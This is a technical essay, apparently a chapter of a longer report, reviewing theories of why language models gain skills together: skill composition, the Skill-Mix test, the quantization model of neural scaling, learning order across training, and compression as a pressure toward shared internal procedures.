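Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 basic skills and a model that is good at most of them after training on 10 billion tokens. Three tenfold increases take the data to 10 trillion tokens and cut the excess error to about an eighth. The larger model should then be as good at most combinations of eight skills as the smaller one was at single skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ sets of eight skills, so training on 10¹³ tokens can have shown the model almost none of them. (The progress is expensive, however.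 If parameters grow along with data, each tenfold step takes about a hundred times more computation, and all three take a million times more.)

### Why this would make abilities rise together

In this theory, the share of texts a model gets wrong sets an upper limit on its error for most skills and most combinations of them. When that share falls, these limits fall together, which is one sense in which a model acquires skills together.

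Shared skills also raise the correlation between benchmarks. If each question needs eight skills drawn at random from a pool of 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 questions makes 8,000 draws and covers about 55% of the pool. Each skill comes up 0.8 times per benchmark on average, so it contributes 0.64 (0.8²) to the covariance of two benchmarks and 1.44 (0.8 + 0.64) to the variance of each. Even if the skills were independent across models and their effects added up, the benchmarks would correlate at 0.44 (0.64/1.44). Combining skills could therefore produce some of the wide overlap that Thomson's model needs.

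This calculation assumes that every benchmark draws on the whole pool of skills, which is doubtful for subjects as different as arithmetic and European history. Arora and Goyal allow for separate collections of text, such as news, mathematics and code, that share one set of skills. A model's overall loss is then a weighted average across these collections, and a developer could lower it by improving the model on code alone. They acknowledge that their theory can't predict how fast the error falls in each collection. The theory explains why abilities that appear in the same kind of text improve together, but explaining why law and algebra do so also requires the fact that developers usually train on more text of every kind.

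The theory also depends on three assumptions that it does not derive. The scaling law is the safest of them, because researchers have measured similar curves for many models and the proof depends only on the curves' general shape.

The assumption that performance on questions tracks loss is less well supported. Arora and Goyal prove that suitable questions exist, but their proof uses artificial ones, in which the model must pick which of two lists contains the next word. Exam questions may not behave the same way, and models with the same loss can perform somewhat differently on the same tasks.

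The least realistic assumption is that skills mix at random. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that a few combinations of skills are very common in training data and most are rare. They grouped skills by how often they occur together and used the groups to write 4,000 training examples that combined related skills. On WildBench, a benchmark of complicated requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.3 after training on these examples, compared with 30.8 after training on the same number of examples with randomly paired skills. So it matters which skills are combined, and a theory that assumes random combinations may overestimate how well models handle unusual ones.

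### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests the theory's main prediction. It uses 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (reasoning from "if P then Q" and P to Q), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each question combines a random topic with several random skills. The answer must be a short text on that topic that uses all the skills and has one fewer sentence than there are skills. These questions are hard for people too, and the researchers needed over seven minutes for each one with four skills.

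GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, graded the texts, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Each model had three attempts at each combination, and only the best one counted. The table shows the percentage of combinations on which each model earned full marks.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
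| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Yu and colleagues also argued that GPT-4 must have produced combinations it had never seen. They made the test harder by dropping the 17 most common skills and deducting points for naming a skill, which lowered GPT-4's score to 12% for five skills and 8% for six. From the frequency of skills and topics in a public collection of web text, they estimated that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones would appear in training data. By this estimate, at least a third of GPT-4's five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill ones were new. But the researchers multiplied the frequencies of the separate skills, which also assumes random mixing, and they checked that assumption only for pairs. The web text may also differ from GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not published.

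Some models that did well on ordinary benchmarks did badly on Skill-Mix. Qwen-14B-Chat beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, but scored lower on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspected that developers had trained several models on material resembling the popular tests. If so, a model can score higher on many benchmarks without getting better at combining skills.

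These results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far stronger than GPT-4. Later work on the same test is more informative about what combining skills involves. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on texts written by GPT-4. These texts combined literary and rhetorical skills in pairs and threes, but used other skills, such as logic and reasoning about what people believe, only one at a time.

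On these other skills, training on single-skill texts alone raised the score for one skill from 46% to 87%, but the score for three skills only from 4% to 5%. If combining skills required only succeeding at each one, 87% on single skills would give about 0.87³, or 66%, for three. Adding texts that combined literary and rhetorical skills raised the three-skill score to 37%, but the five-skill score reached only 2%.

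Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a more general skill of combining skills. Arora and Goyal's theory does not include such a skill, because it treats competence at combinations of skills as a by-product of lower loss. But this skill would matter a good deal for the general factor, because all complex tasks would share it.

### When enough skills are connected

Nayak and Varshney (2024) describe composition differently in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models*. In their account, a language model first learns concepts from texts. It can learn a concept from a text once it knows every other concept in that text, so each new concept may make more texts useful. Concepts then support skills at several levels, and an advanced skill also requires certain skills from the level below.

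Two skills at the same level become linked when they occur together often enough in training and the model has the prerequisites for both. Nayak and Varshney assume that if skill A is linked to B, and B to C, the model can also combine A with C. Under this assumption, it can do any task whose skills all lie in one connected group.

Random networks of this kind change abruptly. As long as each skill has fewer than one link on average, the network consists of small separate groups. Above one, a single large group appears, and the share γ of skills that belong to it satisfies

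γ = 1 − e^(−cγ),

where c is the average number of links per skill. With c at 1.5, the large group contains 58% of the skills. At 2 it contains 80%, and at 3 it contains 94%. A task that needs four skills from this level succeeds with a probability of at least γ⁴, which is 12%, 40% and 78% in the three cases.

Training needs to link only a small share of skill pairs for the model to be able to combine most of them. With 1,000 skills and an average of two links per skill, training would have linked only 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.2%. Yet 64% of all pairs would lie in the large group, and the model could combine them. Tasks that use skills from the same level would all become possible at about the same model size, whatever their subject. If a task mixes easy and very advanced skills, its accuracy rises in stages with plateaus between them. In this account, models acquire abilities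 together more suddenly than in Arora and Goyal's theory, in which competence improves gradually.

This view depends on links between skills passing along chains, but *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a case where they don't. In the experiment, models learned skills for transforming strings of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Each skill was stored as a block of 20 learned vectors placed in front of the input, and the model's parameters stayed unchanged. The models practised each new skill alongside operations they already knew, but never alongside another new skill.

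The models combined the new skills with the familiar operations at a median accuracy of 100% in either order. But when the researchers put two new skills in front of one input, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4%, depending on the model. Both skills had links to the same familiar operations, so under Nayak and Varshney's assumption the models should have been able to combine them.

Training skills together helped them combine, but only with the skills they were trained with. On one model, skills trained alongside other learned skills combined with a median accuracy of 98%. Accuracy fell to 12.7% when the other skill was replaced with a separately trained block that did the same operation and worked at least 90% of the time alone. Skills learned this way are therefore not interchangeable, even when each works alone.

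The setting is narrow, since the models had at most 7 billion parameters and could not adapt internally to the new skills. Skills written as procedures with worked examples did better than learned vectors. When a 7-billion-parameter model had to edit two different fields of a record, written procedures scored within ten points of making the edits one after the other for 16 of 18 pairs of skills, while the learned vectors failed for all 18. Skills a model acquires together in pretraining may therefore combine much more easily than skills a developer adds later.

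### The order in which models learn

If complex abilities are built from simpler ones, models should learn the simpler ones first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that skills appear in a stable order that reflects how they combine. They wrote 91 small tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural, naming a capital city or translating a word. The other 38 chain simple tasks, for example by turning "run" into "RUNNING" or translating "hola" into English and reversing it to get "olleh".

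They followed nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about twenty saved versions of each from the first trillion tokens of training. Some results also include a tenth model. They counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed a fixed level, usually 80%.

The order was much the same across models. Copying came first, then simple changes to strings, then grammatical changes, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The orders were also similar between models trained mostly on code and models trained mostly on ordinary language, with a correlation of 0.87.

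The dependence between tasks was looser. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts, as predicted. In the other 22 (29%), it appeared before one part (19 cases) or both (three cases). Those three all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence and the composite versions use single words, so the simple version may just have been harder.

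Even the 54 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get both right only 72% of the time. Both simple tasks have then passed the 80% mark, but the composite task has not. For this reason alone, a composite task would tend to reach 80% later than the simple tasks, whether or not the network uses the same mechanisms to solve it.

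The agreement between models also depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best score on it, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. They reasonably argue that this relative measure is misleading, because a model that never gets above 10% on a task counts as having learned it at 5%. But the fixed threshold is also biased, because every task that a model never learned ties for last place. Some of the 0.81 correlation therefore comes from models of this size failing to learn the same tasks, rather than from learning the others in the same order.

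In the study's last test, Liu and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity on each task over prompts that it answered correctly. The result is a list of numbers called a function vector. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted the model's accuracy on it throughout training from its accuracy on other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. Averaged over 26 composite tasks, R² (here the squared correlation between the predicted and real curves) ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. The typical error was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

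Tasks that look alike inside a network tend to improve at the same time, as we would expect if they share components. But most accuracy curves rise during training, so any two will correlate to some extent. The method also needs some correct answers to compute the vector, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a task but can't forecast an ability the model doesn't yet have.

When the researchers used only simple tasks for the predictions, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. For the largest model, R² was slightly higher with simple tasks alone (0.86, against 0.84 with all tasks), but the error rose from 10 to 24 points. The simple tasks therefore predicted the shape of the curves but not their height. Results on other composite tasks add information that results on simple tasks lack. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding on Skill-Mix that practice at combining some skills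 helped with combining others.

### Having the parts without the combination

Models can also have every skill a task needs but fail to combine them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave twelve open models prompts with examples of two simple tasks and of the two combined. One symbol meant that the model should replace words with their opposites, and another meant that it should swap two words. The right answer for "Rich Humble" with both symbols is "Proud Poor".

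Adding examples of the combined task to the prompt improved accuracy on that task, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually reduced it. When the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on combined tasks fell by 7.5 points on average. The models often did only one of the two operations, and more examples of an operation in the prompt made them more likely to do that one. They seemed to match the question to whichever examples looked similar, rather than treat it as a task with two steps.

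Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help. Numbering the steps and marking where each simple example belonged, with question marks for the missing parts, worked better. For one Mistral model, accuracy rose from 71% with plain examples to 78% with intermediate steps and 88% with numbered ones. This suggests that the models had the component skills and mainly failed to identify where each one applied. The experiments did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5, and several of the models tested got most questions right without help.

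Models combine skills much more reliably when they can work in stages. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, pairs of skills that almost never worked together in a single call succeeded 88% to 100% of the time when the model wrote out the first result and then applied the second skill in a new call. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so being unable to combine two skills in one pass matters less than it once would have.

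### Removing a part or a combination

On this view, damaging a basic skill should weaken every ability that uses it, in every subject. How far benchmark scores fall depends on how common the skill is. If there are 10,000 equally common skills and each question needs eight, losing one skill affects one question in 1,250, and a developer would hardly notice. If half of all questions need a skill, a model that lost it would lose up to half the marks on every benchmark. Improving a basic skill should raise scores just as widely, provided the model has the other skills the questions need.

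A single combination should be much harder to remove. Suppose a developer wants a model that can translate from French and write in capitals, but can't translate from French into capitals. Deleting every training text that shows the two skills together should not work, because in Arora and Goyal's theory a model learns most combinations without having seen them. Damaging either skill would work, but would also harm every other ability that uses it. Models sometimes fail to combine skills they have, so a model might have both skills and lack the combination. Even then, a user could probably get the same result by asking for the translation first and the capitals second.

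## The view that skills are separate units learned in a common order

Scores on different tests could also rise together even if no two tests have a skill in common. This would happen if every language model learned the same long list of facts and skills in the same order, starting with the most useful, and models differed only in how far down the list they got. A stronger model would then know everything a weaker one knows and more, so it would do at least as well on every test.

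*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn separate skills in a common order, though its aim was to explain scaling rather than the general capability factor. Pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and data, yet some abilities seem to appear all at once. The paper's explanation is that models learn in many small, sudden steps, and the average over thousands of these steps looks smooth.

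### From a list of skills to a scaling law

The theory makes three assumptions. Predicting text breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge and skill, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a number sequence, and a model has either learned a given piece or it hasn't. Michaud and colleagues call these pieces quanta. Some quanta help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequency of use follows a power law. If you rank the quanta from most to least used, the share of predictions that depend on quantum k is

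p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number, and dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.5, the first quantum matters for 38% of predictions, the tenth for 1.2% and the hundredth for 0.04%.

Now suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum. The average loss on it is a if the model has learned that quantum and b if it hasn't. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of

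L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)),

where the last step replaces the sum with an integral. Here a is the unavoidable part. The excess, or reducible loss, is proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.5, a model with 100 quanta lacks the one it needs for 7.6% of predictions, and a model with 1,000 quanta lacks it for 2.4%. Ten times as many quanta therefore cut the reducible loss by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

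Michaud and colleagues connect this to network size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with N parameters can then hold a number of quanta proportional to N, and its reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

A network needs more text to learn rarer quanta. Suppose it needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. The number of quanta learned, n, is therefore proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5, ten times as much data gives 4.6 times as many quanta and cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.2 for ten times as many parameters. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it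 comes up.

### A problem made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, an artificial problem they designed to fit it. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 ordinary bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is assigned three of the ordinary bits, and the network must output whether an odd or even number of them are on. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4.

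Small networks with a single hidden layer behaved much as the theory predicts. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. With more parameters or data, the networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. Rare subtasks also took less extra time to learn than expected. A subtask that came up a tenth as often took about 6.5 times as long to learn, instead of the predicted ten.

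A likely reason is the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began to improve quickly on it only after nearly finishing the common one, a pattern they call the domino effect. They used Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales its steps, so a weak signal doesn't necessarily lead to a small step.

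The effect is clearest in a simpler optimizer that moves every parameter by a fixed amount and uses the signal only to choose the direction. The common skill determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it. After that the rare skill does, and the steps are just as large.

In the extreme case, which Liu and colleagues call the domino model, each skill takes the same time to learn, however rare it is. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of training steps S, and the reducible loss falls as S^(−α) instead of S^(−α/(α+1)). On multitask sparse parity, the exponents for the best optimizer settings tended to fall between the two predictions. In both cases, though, skills are learned in the same order, which is what matters for the general factor.

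Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the learning curves mathematically for a simplified model with the parity skills built in. The strength of skill k, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

r_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1) e^(−c p_k T)),

where T is training time, r_0 is the strength at the start and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. The strength stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply, after a time proportional to 1/p_k. With α = 0.6, as in their main experiment, the second skill takes three times as long as the first and the fifth takes thirteen times as long.

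Real networks have to discover the skills, so Nam and colleagues adjusted one constant in the formula to match a network trained on a single skill. The formula then predicted fairly well when each skill would appear in a network trained on five. Similar adjustments worked for data (about 800 examples per skill) and network width (about four hidden neurons per skill). The predictions were less accurate for width, because networks with too few neurons sometimes learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one.

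These results show that a network can learn skills separately. But the skills in multitask sparse parity are separate by design, since only one subtask is active at a time, whereas the skills used in ordinary text may not be. Nam and colleagues also note that their model can't represent complicated interactions between skills.

### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text at different sizes. Across the first six sizes, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. If α has that value, ten times as many quanta would cut the reducible loss by only 17%.

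If each prediction depended on one quantum, the loss on a given token should drop once, at the size where models learn that quantum. Some tokens show a single drop, but most improve at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics and call the tokens with a single drop monogenic and the others polygenic, meaning that several quanta contribute to the prediction. Even the single drops could be noise, because the study trained only one model at each size.

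Polygenic predictions, which draw on several quanta each, complicate the theory in two ways. They violate the assumption of one quantum per prediction that was used to derive the loss. They also mean that different tasks may well draw on some of the same quanta, in which case the theory would include the shared components that the common list seemed to make unnecessary.

Michaud and colleagues used gradients to find candidate quanta. The gradient of a prediction's loss lists how strongly each parameter affects that loss, so two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and clustered them into 400 groups by gradient. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing number sequences, and the correct number varied. In most groups, the model predicted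 the same token every time, though usually for a common reason.

The sizes of the groups should follow the same power law as the quanta. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the measured slope was −1.24, while the exponent of 0.083 implies −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the predicted slope but also with many others. When they ran the method on the parity problem, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The clustering also puts each token in a single group, which assumes that every prediction depends on only one quantum.

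They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Language models typically improve gradually, and a theory with a smooth underlying process may be simpler than one in which most tasks depend on many hidden steps.

A more recent test concerns how parameters and data combine. In the quantization model, both limit the same number n, so a small model already at capacity gains little from extra data. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, so extra data should help every model equally. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, repeating the text several times.

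Extra data helped the larger models more. A formula based on quanta predicted the loss with a typical error of 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for the Chinchilla formula, even though the quanta formula had one fewer adjustable number. Adding a number for how sharply the limit switches from parameters to data reduced the error to 0.0080. The result supports the idea that parameters and data limit some common quantity, but that quantity needn't be a count of discrete skills.

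### How a common order produces a general factor

Suppose every model learns the same quanta in the same order, and a model's score on a test is the share of the test's quanta it has learned. The score then depends only on n, the number of quanta the model has learned, and never falls as n rises. Every test therefore ranks the models in the same order, apart from ties, whatever subjects the tests cover.

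This is joint acquisition in its purest form. If a share π_k of models has quantum k and a smaller share π_l has the rarer quantum l, the correlation between the two across models is

√[π_l (1 − π_k) / (π_k (1 − π_l))].

This correlation is always positive. It is 0.67 if 60% of models have one quantum and 40% have the other, and 0.25 if the shares are 80% and 20%. Even weak correlations add up across broad tests, as in the earlier formula for skills acquired together.

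In its strict form, the theory predicts that all benchmarks rank models identically, but real benchmarks don't. Noise in the scores explains some of the disagreement, but not why benchmarks of the same kind agree slightly more with each other in Epoch AI's data. If all models learned skills in a single common order, a benchmark's subject should not affect how it ranks them.

Differences in training data could account for this. If a developer uses more legal text, law quanta become more common in the data and the model learns them earlier. The table below covers six models, two at each of three levels of strength. One test uses only law quanta and another uses only mathematics quanta. Each cell gives the number of law quanta learned, followed by the number of mathematics quanta.

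| Total quanta | Favoured subject | Same order for all | 60% from favoured subject | 80% from favoured subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Law | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 8, 2 |
| 10 | Mathematics | 5, 5 | 4, 6 | 2, 8 |
| 20 | Law | 10, 10 | 12, 8 | 16, 4 |
| 20 | Mathematics | 10, 10 | 8, 12 | 4, 16 |
| 30 | Law | 15, 15 | 18, 12 | 24, 6 |
| 30 | Mathematics | 15, 15 | 12, 18 | 6, 24 |
| **Correlation between tests** | | **1.00** | **0.56** | **−0.43** |

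A modest difference in emphasis weakens the correlation considerably, and a large one reverses it. The correlation also depends on how widely the models vary in strength. If the two strongest models had learned 90 quanta instead of 30, the correlation in the 60% case would be 0.83. Collections that mix very weak and very strong models should therefore show a stronger general factor than collections of similar models, which fits the drop Kearns found after correcting for model size.

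Producing these differences in quanta takes a larger difference in the training text. When data is the limit, doubling the amount of legal text multiplies the number of law quanta by only 2^(1/(α+1)), or 1.6 when α = 0.5. If the two subjects have equally long lists with the same power law, a developer would need about 65% legal text for 60% of the quanta to be legal, and about 89% for 80% of them to be. Most developers train on mostly the same internet text, so their lists are probably similar, and the implicit curriculum study found a broadly similar order across four model families.

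If n were fixed, the correlation in this example would be −1, because each extra law quantum would replace a mathematics one. But Kearns's correlations stayed positive after the correction for model size. This is consistent with the theory if models of the same size still differ in how much they have learned, for instance because some trained on more or better text.

### Does the order have to be exact?

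Even models trained on the same data don't always learn skills in the same order. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten models at each size had different random seeds, which set the parameters' starting values. The tasks were simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers or completing a sentence with the right person's name.

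Each ability appeared suddenly, but at different points in training for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten models learned to repeat the number sequence.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the delays to attention heads, the parts of a network that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. To repeat a sequence, for instance, a network needs heads that draw on the right earlier tokens. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a model just after an ability appeared into the same model just before it appeared. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

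They also trained small networks to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The networks learned the outputs one at a time, in an order that changed with the seed. The outputs were equally common and equally hard, so there was no reason for a fixed order, and the result doesn't contradict the quantization model.

Another of their artificial tasks is more of a problem for the idea that frequency alone sets the order. The rule was the same throughout, but longer inputs made the relevant positions harder to find. With the longest inputs, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers steered their attention heads towards the right positions. Difficulty therefore matters as well as frequency. Networks of a similar design could still learn skills in a common order if the same skills are difficult for all of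 them.

Baherwani and colleagues see their findings as support for the quantization model, because abilities did appear in sudden steps. A simple calculation suggests that random timing would not much weaken the correlations behind the general factor. Suppose that a weak model has each skill with a probability of 0.4 and a strong model with a probability of 0.6, independently of its other skills. If half the models are weak and half are strong, any two skills correlate at only 0.04, but two tests that use 50 skills each, none of them shared, correlate at 0.68. Test scores can therefore correlate strongly even if models learn skills in different orders, as long as stronger models tend to learn more skills of every kind.

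Skills needn't be all or nothing. In Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, the list of skills comes from the structure of the data. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a grid and connects neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. If the connections are random and fairly sparse, the points form separate clusters, and each cluster is a subtask with its own function. Percolation theory, the mathematics of such random clusters, predicts their sizes. At the critical density, just before one giant cluster forms, the kth largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2), so α = 1 follows from the theory and is no longer adjustable.

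A network in this model learns each cluster's function gradually. Its capacity goes wherever it reduces the loss most, which at first is the largest cluster. As the error there shrinks, some capacity goes to the next largest, and so on, so the network improves on many clusters at once. In Brill's borderline case, which includes a common type of neural network, the remaining error on cluster k is roughly k/K, where K is the rank of the first cluster the network hasn't started on. If K doubles, the error halves on every cluster the network had already started. Scores therefore rise together as networks grow, without sudden steps.

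So far the evidence for the percolation model comes from simulations. Its predictions matched the results of a simple statistical method on simulated clusters, but Brill has not shown that text has this structure. The predicted exponent, α = 1, is also hard to reconcile with the loss of real models, which falls much more slowly as parameters are added. Brill suggests that a network's effective capacity may grow more slowly than its number of parameters. If capacity grew in proportion to the network's width, the predicted exponent for the Chinchilla models would be 0.39, close to the measured 0.34.

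### Adding and removing a skill

If the general factor comes from a common order, changing one skill should have little effect on the others. Suppose that a developer multiplies the examples of a quantum at rank k by m. Its new frequency matches that of a quantum at rank

k × m^(−1/(α+1)).

With α = 0.5, giving a quantum ten times as many examples moves it from rank 1,000 to about rank 215. A model with room for 500 quanta then learns it instead of the least useful of the original 500, which matters for only about one prediction in 29,000. If the limit is data rather than room in the model, and the developer adds new examples without removing others, the model doesn't lose any quanta.

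To remove a quantum, a developer has to delete enough of its examples to leave fewer than τ. When data is the limiting factor and the model has learned n quanta, the training set contains (n/k)^(α+1) times as many examples of quantum k as the model needs. If n = 1,000 and α = 0.5, the quantum at rank 500 has 2.8 times as many examples as needed, so deleting about two thirds of them is enough. The quantum at rank 10 has 1,000 times as many as needed, so the developer would have to find and delete more than 99.9% of them. Specialised knowledge should therefore be much easier to remove than basic skills, which is encouraging for developers who want to filter dangerous topics out of pretraining data.

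All of this assumes that quanta are independent. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, could be more realistic. A model that can't subtract can't do long division, so removing subtraction would also remove long division, though the reverse may not hold. Adding examples of long division would help little until the model could subtract. Deleting the plain subtraction exercises might not remove subtraction, because the network could learn it from worked examples of long division. Researchers have since used parity tasks that build on one another to test this kind of dependence.

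The more skills depend on a quantum, the harder it is for a developer to change that quantum without affecting other skills. The last skill in a chain of dependence is easy to isolate because nothing else depends on it, but the first is harder to isolate, like the basic skills in Arora and Goyal's theory.

Skills can also interfere with each other because they have to fit into the same network. *Physics of Skill Learning*, by Liu and colleagues, proposes a geometry model that represents each skill as a direction in the space of a network's parameters. A skill improves as the parameters move in its direction. If training moves them a distance δ along the direction t_i of skill i, skill j changes by δ × (t_i · t_j), which is zero if the two directions are at right angles.

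When there are fewer skills than parameters, all the skSkills' directions can be at right angles, so a developer can change one skill without affecting the others. Some directions have to overlap once skills outnumber parameters. Liu and colleagues simulated up to 100 skills in only ten dimensions, where the dot product of two random directions is about 0.3 in size. Some skills never developed, and others ended up worse than random guessing because more common skills moved the parameters in the wrong direction.

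Random overlaps are as likely to hurt as to help, so they can't explain why scores rise together. But because of them, training one skill could slightly disturb many others, even those never used in the same task. In a million dimensions the typical overlap is only about 0.001, although a network of that size would have many more skills to disturb.

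## The view that compression favours shared machinery

The theories of Thomson and of Arora and Goyal assume that different tasks use the same skills, but don't explain why a network would work that way. Compression may explain it. Learning to predict text is mathematically the same as learning to store it in less space, and one copy of a procedure takes less space than twenty. If this reasoning is right, a network that learns to predict well will build general procedures that many tasks use, and a network with better procedures will do better on all of those tasks.

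### Why prediction is compression

Arithmetic coding uses a language model's predictions to turn a text into a string of zeros and ones, which can be sent to someone who has the same model. As *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) describes it, the sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender keeps the part for the actual token, then divides that part the same way for the next token.

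Suppose a text begins "The cat slept on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 1/2, "sofa" 1/4 and everything else 1/4. "Mat" then gets the interval from 0 to 0.5, and "sofa" gets 0.5 to 0.75. The next token is "sofa". For the token after that, the model gives "and" and a full stop a probability of 1/2 each, so the full stop gets the upper half of the interval for "sofa", from 0.625 to 0.75. If the text ends there, the sender can transmit only 101, because every binary number that begins 0.101 lies in that interval. The receiver runs the same model, calculates the same intervals and recovers the text.

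The final interval has a width of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the code has −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. In general, a text of n tokens takes about

Σ −log₂ p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

bits, where the sum runs over all n tokens. This is also the model's total prediction error, so dividing by n gives the pretraining loss (up to a constant, because developers usually use natural logarithms). A worse model that gave "sofa" a probability of only 1/16 would need five bits for the same text.

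Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that any compressor can also be used as a predictor. The shorter the code it gives a continuation, the more likely it predicts that continuation to be.

### The argument for sharing

The receiver can't decode anything without the model, so the full cost of storing a text is

bits for the model + bits for the text, given the model.

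Suppose that m tasks need the same procedure, such as multiplying two numbers, and that it takes up s bits of the model. Separate copies take ms bits. A shared copy takes s bits, plus c bits for each task that calls it, since the network must recognise a multiplication problem and pass on the right numbers. Sharing therefore saves

ms − (s + mc) = (m − 1)s − mc

bits. With 20 tasks, a procedure of 10,000 bits and a calling cost of 500, separate copies take 200,000 bits and the shared version takes 20,000. Even with only two tasks, sharing pays if a call costs less than half as much as a copy.

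Sharing can also speed up learning. If a network needs 1,000 examples to learn multiplication and each of the 20 tasks supplies 100, it has enough examples in total to learn one shared procedure, but too few from any single task to learn a separate procedure for that task.

The problem with the storage argument is that pretraining loss counts only the bits for the text, not the bits for the model. A network with twenty copies of a procedure has the same loss as a network with one if they make the same predictions, so duplicates don't raise the loss when a network has room to spare. Delétang and colleagues did count the size of the model, and found that the best size then depends on the amount of data. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than it could save by compressing one gigabyte of text.

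But pretraining uses far more text than that. Ten trillion tokens compressed to three bits each take up 30 trillion bits, while 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each can hold at most 1.1 trillion. A network of that size can't memorise all its training text, so space is scarce overall even though the loss doesn't penalise any particular duplicate.

The pressure to share machinery is also weaker for rare tasks. Suppose memorising one answer takes 30 bits. A task that comes up ten times takes 300 bits to memorise, which is less than the 500 needed to connect it to the shared procedure. If it comes up a hundred times, memorising it takes 3,000 bits, so connecting it takes fewer. We should therefore expect more sharing among common tasks than among rare ones.

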